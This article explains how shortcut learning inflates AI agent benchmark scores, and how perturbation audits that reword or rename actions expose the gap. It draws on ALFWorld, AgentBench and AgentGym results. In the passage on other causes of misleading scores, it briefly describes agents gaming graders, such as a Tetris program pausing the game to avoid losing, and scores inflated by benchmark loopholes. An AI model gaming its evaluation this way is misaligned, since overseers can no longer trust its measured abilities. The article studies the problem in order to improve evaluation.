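# Shortcut learning in agent benchmarks: why environment-specific scores can overstate general capability

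## What a shortcut is, and why an agent's score can hide one

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that repeatedly reads an observation, chooses an action and sees the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in an environment such as a simulated shop, house, database, code repository or game. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes. Shortcut learning is one reason a success rate can overstate an agent's abilities. A shortcut is a rule that earns a high score on the original test but fails when an incidental feature of the test changes.

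Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks in a simulated web shop, where they choose products with the action "click". The developers rename that action "press", update the instructions to match, and leave the products, pages and tasks unchanged. One agent reads the new instructions and still completes about 60 tasks. The other keeps typing "click", which the shop rejects, and completes only 5. These numbers are invented, but *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure after the same change, with a trained agent typing "click" again right after the shop told it to use "press". In a different version of the shop, renaming cut one agent's score from 61.2 to 4.4.

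### Clever Hans and the stars and moons

Psychologists met the problem long before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Clever Hans across Germany, where Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic and calendar questions with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then brought in other questioners and fitted the horse with blinders. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners had been tensing slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxing at the last one, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

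Nobody had cheated, and Hans was skilled at reading people, not at arithmetic. Critics later pointed out that the proof was incomplete because Pfungst never managed the converse test, in which a questioner gives the cue at a wrong number and the horse follows it. Researchers now use both tests on AI agents, removing a cue in one and planting a false cue in the other.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account for machine learning, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with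 the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes move to other corners.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). The network had learned to use location. All three rules score equally well as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. A conventional test on fresh examples therefore won't reveal the shortcut, although it would reveal ordinary overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind. To detect the shortcut, testers need out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data.

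Shortcut learning also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and to base its guess on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They doubt that more data solves the problem, because very large datasets contain the same patterns.

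They also concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. A classifier that will only see cows in pastures can do its job by relying on grass, and a shopping agent can rely on button names if its shop never changes them. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore disputes the claim that the score reflects a transferable skill, meaning one that still works when the wording, layout or environment changes but the underlying task does not.

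Early evidence of shortcut learning in agents came from Atari games, where agents learn by trial and error from the points they win. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained an agent on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. It scored 31.4 in the default version and 15.8 in a version where some cars change speed, although an agent trained in that second version reached 29.9. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered Amidar, in which the player earns points by tracing line segments on a board. When they filled in one segment before play began, which if anything left the agent closer to finishing the level, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Scores can also fall because an altered game is harder, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep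 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, removed much of this uncertainty by making the games easier. In Pong, for example, they froze the opponent's paddle while the ball approached the agent, because agents had learned to follow that paddle instead of the ball. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 altered ones. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from raw pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, though its average over a wider set of altered games stayed above the level of expert humans.

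The Atari agents each learned one game from scratch. A language model starts with broad knowledge and can read instructions, so it may behave differently.

### How an agent works and how a benchmark scores it

Gu and colleagues write the procedure down formally. At the start of a task the agent receives a description of the environment, the task itself, and a specification of the interface. The interface is the set of names, formats and descriptions through which the environment offers its actions; for each action it gives a name, an account of what the action does, and the form in which to call it. In round t the agent then produces an action as text:

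action(t) ~ π(environment description, task, interface, observations up to t)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the sign "~" means that the choice can involve chance. The environment parses the text. If the call is valid, the environment carries it out and returns the next observation. The loop ends when the agent solves the task or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The whole record of observations and actions is a trajectory, τ, and the environment assigns it an outcome r(τ), usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over N tasks,

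success rate = [r(τ₁) + r(τ₂) + … + r(τ_N)] / N

The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and passes the model's actions to the environment. It also affects scores, for example by determining how much of a long history stays in the model's context.

The formula uses only the outcome, so an agent that checked five products against the request and an agent that clicked the first result and got lucky both receive a 1.

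One of the benchmarks that Gu and colleagues altered is AgentBench, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built to compare language models as agents. It tested 27 models in eight environments, whereas most earlier agent benchmarks covered only one. The table gives the measure used in each environment and the score of GPT-4, the strongest model in that first comparison.

| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | GPT-4, 2023 |
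|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs shell commands on a Linux machine | Success rate | 42.4 |
| Database | Queries and edits tables in SQL | Success rate | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a large store of linked facts | F1 (overlap with the correct answers) | 58.8 |
| Digital card game | Plays a turn-based battle against a fixed opponent | Win rate | 74.5 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Uncovers a hidden story through yes-or-no questions | Share of the story recovered | 16.6 |
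| Household (ALFWorld) | Finds, treats and places objects in a text-based house | Success rate | 78.0 |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | Searches for and buys a product that fits a request | Reward for the match | 61.1 |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | Picks the right operation on a web page | Success rate per step | 29.0 |

Only three of AgentBench's eight measures are success rates for whole tasks, so it is imprecise to call an AgentBench result a "success rate." To calculate an overall score, Liu and colleagues divided each score by the average of all models in that environment, then averaged the results across environments. This kept web shopping, where scores run high, from dominating the overall score. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the commercial models averaged 2.15 and the openly available ones 0.51.

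None of the open models in that comparison solved more than 12% of the household tasks. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that fine-tuning has since raised small open models to between 70 and 90% in ALFWorld, and that reinforcement learning has raised one to 90.8%. However, it also reports that a script that observes almost nothing scores even higher.

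How the 2023 models failed matters for interpreting such gains. Across all models, 64.1% of household runs ended because the agent issued an action outside the permitted set, and 53.3% of database runs ended because it broke the required format. A model could therefore have improved its scores a lot in these two environments just by learning which strings the environment accepts, which is useful but far short of being able to plan a household task.

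### Why training can make a shortcut pay

Developers have two main ways to improve an agent in an environment. In trajectory fine-tuning, they record a stronger model (the teacher) working through the tasks, often keeping only the good trajectories. They then train the weaker model to produce the teacher's next action at each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task without a teacher and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. More exactly, training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

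In trajectory fine-tuning for the web shop, every recording shows the teacher typing "click" on a product page. A student can match the recordings by reading the action's description and concluding that "click" selects an option, or merely by associating product pages with the word "click". Both methods produce the same predictions, so training gives no reason to prefer reading, and the association is arguably easier to learn. If the recordings came through several interfaces with different action names, a student relying on the association would make errors during training, and the association would lose its advantage. With a single interface, the student makes no such errors, and it loses no points for relying on the association when the benchmark tests it through that same interface.

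Reinforcement learning also allows shortcuts, because a reward for finishing a task doesn't depend on the method. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes a clear case in agents that answer questions by searching for documents. One of the training environments put rare details, such as an exact date of birth, into its questions. An agent could paste the entire question into the search tool, and the rare detail would often bring up the right document. Agents trained there kept doing this on real-world questions, where such details are uncommon. They searched for the question word for word in the vast majority of cases, and when that failed, they almost always just rephrased it. Agents trained without the added details broke questions into parts and found the correct answer more often.

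### The identification problem

Write π_read for a policy that works from the descriptions of the actions and π_habit for a policy that repeats memorised commands. In the original shop, E, both complete 60 of 100 tasks:

Score(π_read; E) = Score(π_habit; E) = 60

Statisticians say that data fail to identify an explanation when a rival explanation predicts the same data. A score of 60 fails to identify which of the two policies an agent uses, because both predict that score. Adding ten thousand tasks through the same interface would measure the score more precisely but would not make the policies easier to tell apart. Real agents make the problem worse by mixing the two. One agent may read descriptions for rare actions and rely on habit for common ones.

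An agent's explanations are probably not a reliable way to detect a shortcut. *Beyond the Task* (2026) tested current multimodal agents (models that take in images as well as text) on requests to find items, with and without a regular pattern in where the items were. GPT-6.1 Sol went first to the correct room 23 percentage points more often with the pattern than without it, yet it mentioned the pattern in only 7% of episodes. When the pattern pointed to the wrong room, it went to that room 59% of the time, against 34% by chance. Gemini 4 Argon stated the pattern in 67% of episodes, but a tester who relied on stated reasons would have missed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's reliance on the pattern.

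Geirhos and colleagues recommend a principle from animal psychology, that by default we shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. The burden of proof is then on whoever claims the ability. This is a sensible way to interpret results, but it can't show that the ability is missing, which requires changing the test.

### How a perturbation audit works

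A perturbation audit changes one feature of a benchmark, keeps the task the same, and compares the scores before and after. In the shop, the auditor replaces "click" with "press" in the list of actions and keeps the description of what the action does. The products, the pages and the rules for success also stay as they were. The same agent then attempts the same tasks in the original shop, E, and in the altered shop, E′:

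score gap = Score(π; E) − Score(π; E′)

A positive gap means the agent's score fell after the change. The agent that drops from 60 to 5 has a gap of 55. If the other agent drops from 60 to 58, its gap is 2.

An agent's score on E′ helps show which policy it learned, because a policy that reads descriptions should do about as well as before, while one that repeats memorised commands should do much worse. But a large drop could also mean that the change made the task harder for every agent. Auditors therefore also test agents that never trained on the original interface. If those agents score about as well on both versions and the trained agent loses most of its score, added difficulty is a poor explanation for the loss. The easier Atari games served the same purpose, with human players as the comparison.

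A small gap between two scores may be noise. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error of one score is about 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 7. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 2 points, but almost never one of 55.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test of this kind: the data must really differ from the training data, the task must still have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle. Careless audits are likely to break the second condition, since a new action name without a usable description may leave the agent with nothing to reason from. The third condition seems right for a new benchmark but less so for an audit. An audit is more informative when some agents pass, because if every agent fails, it is hard to rule out that the auditor broke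 the task.

Besides renaming, auditors can delete information that the agent supposedly needs, plant information that a competent agent should use or distrust, or test the agent in an environment that supplied none of its training data.

A score can mislead for reasons other than shortcuts. If a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in an agent's training data (contamination), the agent may recall the answers, as when a coding model reproduces a published software fix from memory. An agent may also exploit the grader to get credit without doing the task, like the Tetris program in Geirhos and colleagues' survey that paused the game to avoid losing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared five cases of exposed answers or loopholes with a fair baseline and found scores inflated by 0.447 to 1.00, where 1 is a full score. Grading errors can also raise or lower scores. *Follow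 the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit that found incorrect repairs accepted by the software benchmark SWE-bench. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that ambiguous rules in τ²-bench, which tests whether agents follow written policies, lowered agents' scores.

In a renaming audit, a grading error that affects the original and renamed versions alike will mostly cancel out of the gap between their scores. A memorised answer may still work after the renaming, so an agent with a gap near zero could still have earned its score through recall.

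## Household tasks reworded: fine-tuned agents in ALFWorld

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. It is a text version of ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does the same chores in three-dimensional rooms. Several teams later fine-tuned small open models on recorded solutions from the game. When researchers reworded a few of the game's commands in 2025, two agents trained this way lost between a fifth and two-thirds of their scores.

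### How the game works

Each game opens with a goal and a list of the furniture in a room. The list leaves out the movable objects, so the agent has to search for them. In one of Shridhar and colleagues' sample games, the goal is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. The agent walks to a closed drawer and then continues roughly like this:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| open drawer 5 | The drawer holds only a candle |
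| go to countertop 1 | Two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle are there |
| take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | The agent holds a cloth |
| go to sinkbasin 1 | The sink is empty |
| clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The cloth is clean |
| go to bathtubbasin 1 | A bar of soap is there |
| put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | The agent wins |

ALFWorld has six types of goal: putting away one object, putting away two, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. If a command fails for any reason, the game returns "Nothing happens". An agent that uses the wrong word for an action therefore gets the same message as one that reaches for a mug that isn't there.

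The wording already varies a little between studies. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prompts agents to "toggle" objects, while the agent in Shridhar and colleagues' sample game has to "use" a lamp.

ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. One has 140 tasks in rooms that also appear in training, with the objects rearranged, and the other has 134 tasks in new rooms.

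Shridhar and colleagues found that their own agents learned shortcuts. When the agents chose from a list of currently valid commands, they quickly overfitted, without learning what objects are for or what an action requires, and solved no tasks when moved to the three-dimensional rooms. The researchers then had the agents write out each command. They also replaced the game's standard goal sentences with goals written by people, which used 66 new verbs such as "chill". With these goals, success in the three-dimensional version fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones.

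### How fine-tuning raised the scores

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt tasks in six environments and kept records of 1,866 good attempts, 336 of them from ALFWorld. They trained Llama 2 chat models on a mix of one part these records to four parts ordinary chatbot conversation. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's ALFWorld score rose from 2% to 84%, and the 70B model's rose from 6% to 86%. GPT-4 itself scored 78%.

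The gains were much smaller in environments with no recordings in the training data. In SciWorld, a text game of science experiments, the 7B model's average reward rose from 5.9 to 13.7. Zeng and colleagues also trained versions on each kind of data alone. On a combined score for six such environments, the 7B model reached 0.67 with the mixture, 0.64 with only conversations and 0.09 with only recordings, so nearly all of the transfer at that size came from the conversations. Only the 70B model gained much from adding the recordings, scoring 1.40 with them and 0.98 without.

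Zeng and colleagues found that training removed many basic mistakes, such as invalid actions and endless repetition, and concluded that it had activated an ability the models already had. But the invalid actions in AgentBench suggest that the models may mostly have learned which commands ALFWorld accepts. Six of the 50 test goals also nearly matched training goals (one asked for a cooled mug instead of a heated one), but six tasks can't account for an 80-point rise.

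Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, worried about overfitting to a format. During training, their model quickly learned to predict the fixed parts of the recordings, such as the labels "Thought" and "Action", but still predicted the content poorly. They therefore rewrote 90% of the recordings as ordinary conversation. They also added examples in which the model should not call a tool. A Llama 2 7B model trained this way scored 20.0 in SciWorld, compared with 16.8 for their rerun of AgentTuning.

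In *AgentGym*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) added more environments instead. They assembled 14 and collected recordings in 11 of them, including SciWorld. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's ALFWorld score from 2% to 77.5%, and a second stage, in which the agent attempted further tasks and trained on its own successes, raised it to 88%. They also tested Zeng and colleagues' 7B agent, which scored 71% in ALFWorld but only 4% in TextCraft, a crafting game that was not in its training recordings.

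### Held-in and held-out scores

An environment is held-in for an agent if some of the agent's training data came from it, and held-out otherwise. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Agent-FLAN and AgentGym on the newer Llama 3 8B and compared them with their own agent, also called AgentRefine, in five environments: ALFWorld, SciWorld, BabyAI (carrying out instructions in simple simulated rooms), PDDL (planning puzzles) and Jericho (long text adventures). The table gives success rates in per cent, with an asterisk for held-in environments.

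| Agent | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2* | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentGym | 61.9* | 47.3* | 18.9* | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Agent-FLAN won three times as many ALFWorld games as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it solved one of the 90 SciWorld tasks, while Llama solved seven. Those counts are small, but the SciWorld progress rate, which gives credit for key steps, shows the same gap more reliably, at 10.9 for Agent-FLAN and 41.1 for Llama. The pattern also appeared with a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. The Agent-FLAN version scored 80.5% in ALFWorld and 5.5% in SciWorld, while the Instruct version scored 67.2% and 42.2%.

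Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The Instruct model in the table's first row comes from the same base but has had extensive further training, so its scores don't show how the other models performed before fine-tuning. Agent-FLAN's 1.1% may therefore be low because it never had that training, rather than because fine-tuning removed an ability. The rebuilt Agent-FLAN also seems to lack the chatbot conversations that Chen and colleagues had mixed in equal parts with their recordings, since Fu and colleagues tested adding such conversations as a separate step. Adding them improved held-out scores.

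Retraining the same agents without their held-in recordings gives a cleaner comparison. Removing 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 samples, about 2%, lowered its ALFWorld score from 67.2% to 1.5%, so the remaining samples taught it almost nothing it could use there. For AgentGym, removing the 5,350 samples that covered ALFWorld, BabyAI and SciWorld, out of 14,485, lowered the score from 61.9% to 5.9%.

### Four changes of wording

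Fu and colleagues then reworded ALFWorld's commands. They changed the instructions, the worked example in the prompt and the game itself to match, so the agents had both a description and a demonstration of the new wording. The table gives success rates in per cent over 134 games.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
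| "clean/cool/heat … with" becomes "… using" | 23.1 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| "drawer 1" becomes "drawer1", and so on | 17.9 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Average of the four rewordings | 20.9 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 50.4 |

The averages differ from the published ones, which are 36.9% for Agent-FLAN and 36.3% for AgentGym, because Fu and colleagues also included the score in the original game and a fifth "perturbation", on which the two agents scored 1.5% and 5.9%. Their appendix shows that this fifth test was the retraining without held-in data, so it changed the agents rather than the wording.

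Rewording lowered Agent-FLAN's score by an average of 29.0 points and AgentGym's by 24.4. With 134 games, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 6 points. The largest drops, of 40 points or more, are therefore far too large to be due to chance, but AgentRefine's rise from 44.8% to 54.5% could well be.

The new wording doesn't seem to be harder in itself. The stronger evidence comes from AgentRefine, which had never trained on ALFWorld, won nearly half its games with the original wording, and averaged no lower after rewording. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also hadn't trained on ALFWorld, did about as well with the new wording as with the old, but it won only a fifth of its games, so its score had little room to fall.

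### What did the agents memorise?

Fu and colleagues conclude that Agent-FLAN and AgentGym had memorised which action goes with which observation. Some of the evidence supports them. Changing "with" to "using" affects only the games in which the agent must clean, cool or heat something, which make up 75 of the 134 games in ALFWorld's new-room test set. Agent-FLAN's wins fell by 61, from 90 to 29, so the entire loss could have come from those 75 games. Its progress rate fell from 79.7 to 58.8, a much smaller drop than in its success rate. We would expect this pattern if the agent could find and pick up a cloth but not clean it, though Fu and colleagues don't break the results down by type of task.

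In a SciWorld transcript, Agent-FLAN was told in its goal that a fork was in the bedroom, but it searched the kitchen. It used ALFWorld's "go to" command and named drawers and countertops, none of which exist in SciWorld.

However, the agents can't have been replaying whole recorded solutions, because the rooms were new and the objects had moved. They could also use new commands. Agent-FLAN won about half of its games, and every game requires moving around, so if the revised game rejected "go to", Agent-FLAN must have typed "move to" several times in each game it won.

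Retraining without the ALFWorld recordings cut Agent-FLAN's score from 67.2% to 1.5%, so the recordings had added 65.7 points. After rewording, the original model still averaged 38.2%, so roughly 56% of that gain remained. The same calculation for AgentGym also gives 56%, although its retraining removed two other environments as well. "Simply memorised" is therefore too strong if it refers to the commands. The remaining gain could come from real skill at planning chores or from a fixed routine for searching rooms, which would still work after rewording. Chen and Chen's script, which observes almost nothing, shows how well a fixed routine can do in this game.

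Formatting errors are the main rival explanation to memorization. Fu and colleagues report that when earlier fine-tuned agents failed in new environments, most of the errors were bad formatting, illogical reasoning or repeated output. In the rewording test, the same error can fit both explanations. An agent that types "drawer 1" when the game requires "drawer1" has made a formatting error by repeating a string from its training data. Leaving out the label that marks an action would also be a formatting error, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent had memorized ALFWorld's commands.

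Repetition could make either kind of error worse. The agents had 30 steps per game and always chose the most likely next word, so they could easily get stuck repeating one rejected command. When Fu and colleagues let the agents choose words with some randomness, AgentRefine's score in the original game rose from 44.8% to 60.1%, so getting stuck probably causes many failures even with the original wording.

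Sorting the rejected commands into old wording, broken format and sensible commands in the wrong place would resolve much of the uncertainty about why scores fell. A simpler check would be to let the reworded game accept the old commands as well, since any points regained must have been lost to wording. Fu and colleagues report neither check. Gu and colleagues, who later renamed actions across 16 environments, did examine the commands a failing agent produced.

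### Varied environments and recorded mistakes

AgentRefine's training data come from invented environments. GPT-4o writes each scenario to suit a short description of a person, including places, objects, a goal and a list of actions. It then plays both a game master, who describes what happens and marks mistakes, and a player, who acts and corrects them. A program checks that the actions match the scenario's rules, that the task ends in success, and that the trajectory contains at least two corrected mistakes. In a sample of steps checked by people, they agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of those it had marked right and 82% of those it had marked wrong.

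The model then trains on these trajectories to maximise

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ) · log π(Tᵢ, Aᵢ | instructions and earlier steps) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, E for the average over trajectories, and Tᵢ and Aᵢ for the written thought and the action at step i. The factor 1(Aᵢ) is 1 if the action was correct and 0 if it was a mistake. A mistake adds nothing to the sum, so training doesn't push the model to repeat it. The mistake does stay in the history that the next step responds to, so the model is still trained to recover from errors.

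Fu and colleagues tested the parts of this method with 8,000 trajectories. When they also trained on the wrong steps, the score fell from 48.5% to 29.9% in ALFWorld and from 7.7% to 3.3% in SciWorld. When they used trajectories without any mistakes or corrections, the ALFWorld score hardly changed (49.3%), but the PDDL score fell from 21.7% to 11.7%. Practice at recovering from mistakes seems to help in some unfamiliar environments.

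The corrections don't explain the resistance to rewording, although Fu and colleagues connect the two. Over the four rewordings, the version without corrections averaged 48.7% and the full version 48.5%. Halving the data to 4,000 trajectories cut the average to about 30%. The number and variety of invented environments, each with its own list of actions, seem to be a better explanation.

Another, simpler reason for AgentRefine's steady scores is that it had never been trained on ALFWorld's original wording, so it had not learned to rely on that wording. Showing that varied data protect an agent from such reliance would require training it on the ALFWorld recordings and the invented environments together, then testing it on a reworded version of the game.

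AgentRefine left ALFWorld out of its training data and scored lower there as a result, 44.8% against Agent-FLAN's 67.2%. But this gap depends on how the agents choose their words. With some randomness in that choice, AgentRefine averaged 60.1% over ten runs, Agent-FLAN 54.7% and AgentGym 64.3%.

### Judging attempts instead of retraining the agent

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, kept the acting model unchanged and trained a second model, called a reward model, to evaluate its work. They first had a fine-tuned agent explore many branching paths through tasks in ALFWorld, SciWorld and a web shop, and used the outcomes to estimate how promising each intermediate state was. The reward model learned to predict those estimates. At test time, an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct made five attempts at a task, and the reward model picked one.

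This raised the average score across nine environments from 52.7 to 61.5. Scores also rose in some environments the reward model had never seen, such as BabyAI (52.1 to 70.6), but not in PDDL, where the score fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

Xia and colleagues also report the rewording test, but their figures for Agent-FLAN, AgentGym and AgentRefine match those of Fu and colleagues to the decimal, so they are not an independent replication. The match includes the retraining result, which Xia and colleagues label as a fifth rewording. Only the results for their own system are new. It scored 54.5% in the original game and averaged 51.3% over the four rewordings, slightly above AgentRefine's 50.4%, but it took five attempts per game while AgentRefine had one.

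The system lost only about 3 points with the reworded commands, even though its reward model was trained on ALFWorld with the original commands and could have learned their wording. This is probably because the reward model only selects the best of five attempts, while a separate model generates the commands and was not trained on ALFWorld recordings.

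## Renaming the actions in AgentBench and AgentGym

Fu and colleagues reworded the commands of a single game. Gu and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 16 environments. Their method, PIPE, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, renames an environment's actions without changing its tasks. Agents fine-tuned on recorded solutions lost nearly all of their score in some environments and almost none in others.

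### What PIPE changes and what it keeps

PIPE is a thin layer of software between the agent and the environment. It replaces each original action name in the instructions and observations with a new one before they reach the agent. When the agent outputs a new name, the layer translates it back and sends the original command to the environment. The environment's tasks, rules and scoring therefore stay the same.

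Every environment has two versions with renamed actions, one using synonyms and the other using meaningless symbols (z1, z2 and so on). Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the action's meaning and was as easy to understand as the original name. In both versions, the layer rejects the old names with an error message.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
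| WebShop, from AgentGym | search, click | find, press | z1, z2 |
| WebShop, from AgentBench | search, click | query, select | z1, z2 |
| SciWorld | pick up, pour, mix | grab, decant, blend | z5, z19, z21 |
| ALFWorld, from AgentGym | go to, take, heat | navigate to, grab, warm | z1, z2, z7 |
| ALFWorld, from AgentBench | THOUGHT, ACTION | THINK, MOVE | z1, z2 |
| Database | Operation, Answer | Execute, Reply | z1, z2 |

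Gu and colleagues call the two altered benchmarks AgentBenchPlus and AgentGymPlus. AgentBenchPlus covers six of AgentBench's eight environments, leaving out the card game and the lateral thinking puzzles. AgentGymPlus covers ten AgentGym environments, leaving out those that need an internet connection. ALFWorld and WebShop appear in both, so there are fewer than 16 distinct environments.

The table shows that the two ALFWorld versions rename different things. The AgentGym version renames the agent's household actions, such as "go to". The AgentBench version renames only the labels that the agent writes before its reasoning and its command, so "go to" still works. Chen and colleagues found that models learn such fixed labels very quickly, so a lower score on the AgentBench version would suggest a formatting habit rather than memorised household commands.

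Contrary to the plan, renaming also changes some of the descriptions, because they use the action's name as an ordinary word. In TextCraft, the crafting game, agents can "get" an object from the inventory. The symbol version describes this as "You can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". An agent can probably guess what z1 means, but it has lost information as well as a familiar word, so the synonym version is the fairer test of whether an agent depends on particular names.

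### Two collapses in AgentBench

The trained agents in AgentBenchPlus are the AgentLM models, which Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 on recordings of GPT-4. Each gap given here is the original score minus the score with renamed actions, although Gu and colleagues reverse the order in part of their paper.

In WebShop, AgentLM-13B (listed as "14b" in one of the paper's tables) scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols, an average drop of 57.5 points. In Database, AgentLM-70B fell from 42% to 2% with synonyms and 13.3% with symbols. Database has 300 questions, so its correct answers fell from 126 to 6 and 40 respectively, which chance can't explain. The smaller AgentLM models' scores fell much less in Database, so larger size didn't prevent the drop there.

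Models without this kind of fine-tuning were mostly stable. GPT-5-mini is an important exception, since its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, though not with synonyms. Because a fairly capable model that had not been tuned on the recordings also failed when the names carried no meaning, AgentLM-13B's score of 3.1 with symbols is weak evidence of a trained habit. The main evidence is its score of 4.4 with synonyms.

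A later, separate test supports that result. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, renamed the actions in WebShop to "find" and "press", and AgentLM-7B's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The model size and synonyms both differed from those in the AgentBench test, so the drop doesn't seem to be due to an unlucky choice of words or a quirk of the 13B model.

Their result for meaningless names is harder to reconcile with PIPE. AgentLM-7B still scored 75.7 when their software showed it names such as "function_01". PIPE rejects the old names, but this software may have passed them on to the shop, which could explain the difference. Tajdini and colleagues don't report which names the agent typed, so it is hard to tell whether it adapted to the new names or kept using the old ones.

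A failed Database run suggests that performance can collapse even when an agent doesn't keep using the old action names. Asked how many medals the United States had won, the agent should have used "Execute" to query the table and then "Reply" to give the answer. Instead, it went straight to "Reply", gave the column heading "Total", and then invented and answered two more questions from an imaginary user. The agent used the new name, but the change seems to have disrupted the procedure it had learned. It still relied on the interface, though it would be wrong to say that it had memorised the command.

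The ALFWorld scores in AgentBenchPlus deserve less weight. Gu and colleagues list 50 test tasks, but the scores differ in steps of 5 points, which would fit 20 tasks. Liu and colleagues had published a development set of 20 ALFWorld tasks alongside the test set of 50, so Gu and colleagues probably used the development set. With 20 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 16 points.

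### How much of the training gain survives?

AgentLM's results don't include scores for the same Llama 2 models before fine-tuning, so we can't say how much of their improvement depended on action names. We can calculate this for AgentGymPlus, because Gu and colleagues tested four open models (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion) before and after fine-tuning them on AgentGym's recordings.

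Here are the scores of Qwen3-8B in SciWorld:

| Qwen3-8B in SciWorld | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Average of the two renamed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 63.3 |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 26.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The fine-tuned agent lost 22.9 points when the action names changed. The untrained model also lost 7.0 points, so renaming apparently makes SciWorld somewhat harder for any model, and training doesn't explain all of the fine-tuned agent's loss. The fine-tuned agent lost 15.8 points more than the untrained model.

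We can reach the same number through the gains. Fine-tuning was worth 26.1 points with the original names and 10.3 with new ones, and the difference is again 15.8. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Dividing the two gains gives the share that survived:

surviving share = (trained, renamed − untrained, renamed) / (trained, original − untrained, original) = 10.3 / 26.1 ≈ 39%

In WebShop, the same agent gained 75.7 points with the original action names (from 10.8 to 86.4) and 68.6 points with new ones (from 13.9 to 82.6), so about 91% of the gain remained. The other three models show the same contrast between the environments.

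| Model | SciWorld gain, original | SciWorld gain, renamed | Surviving share | WebShop gain, original | WebShop gain, renamed | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.9 | 10.3 | 30% | 57.4 | 49.0 | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.0 | 21.1 | 46% | 70.5 | 64.2 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 10.3 | 39% | 75.7 | 68.6 | 91% |
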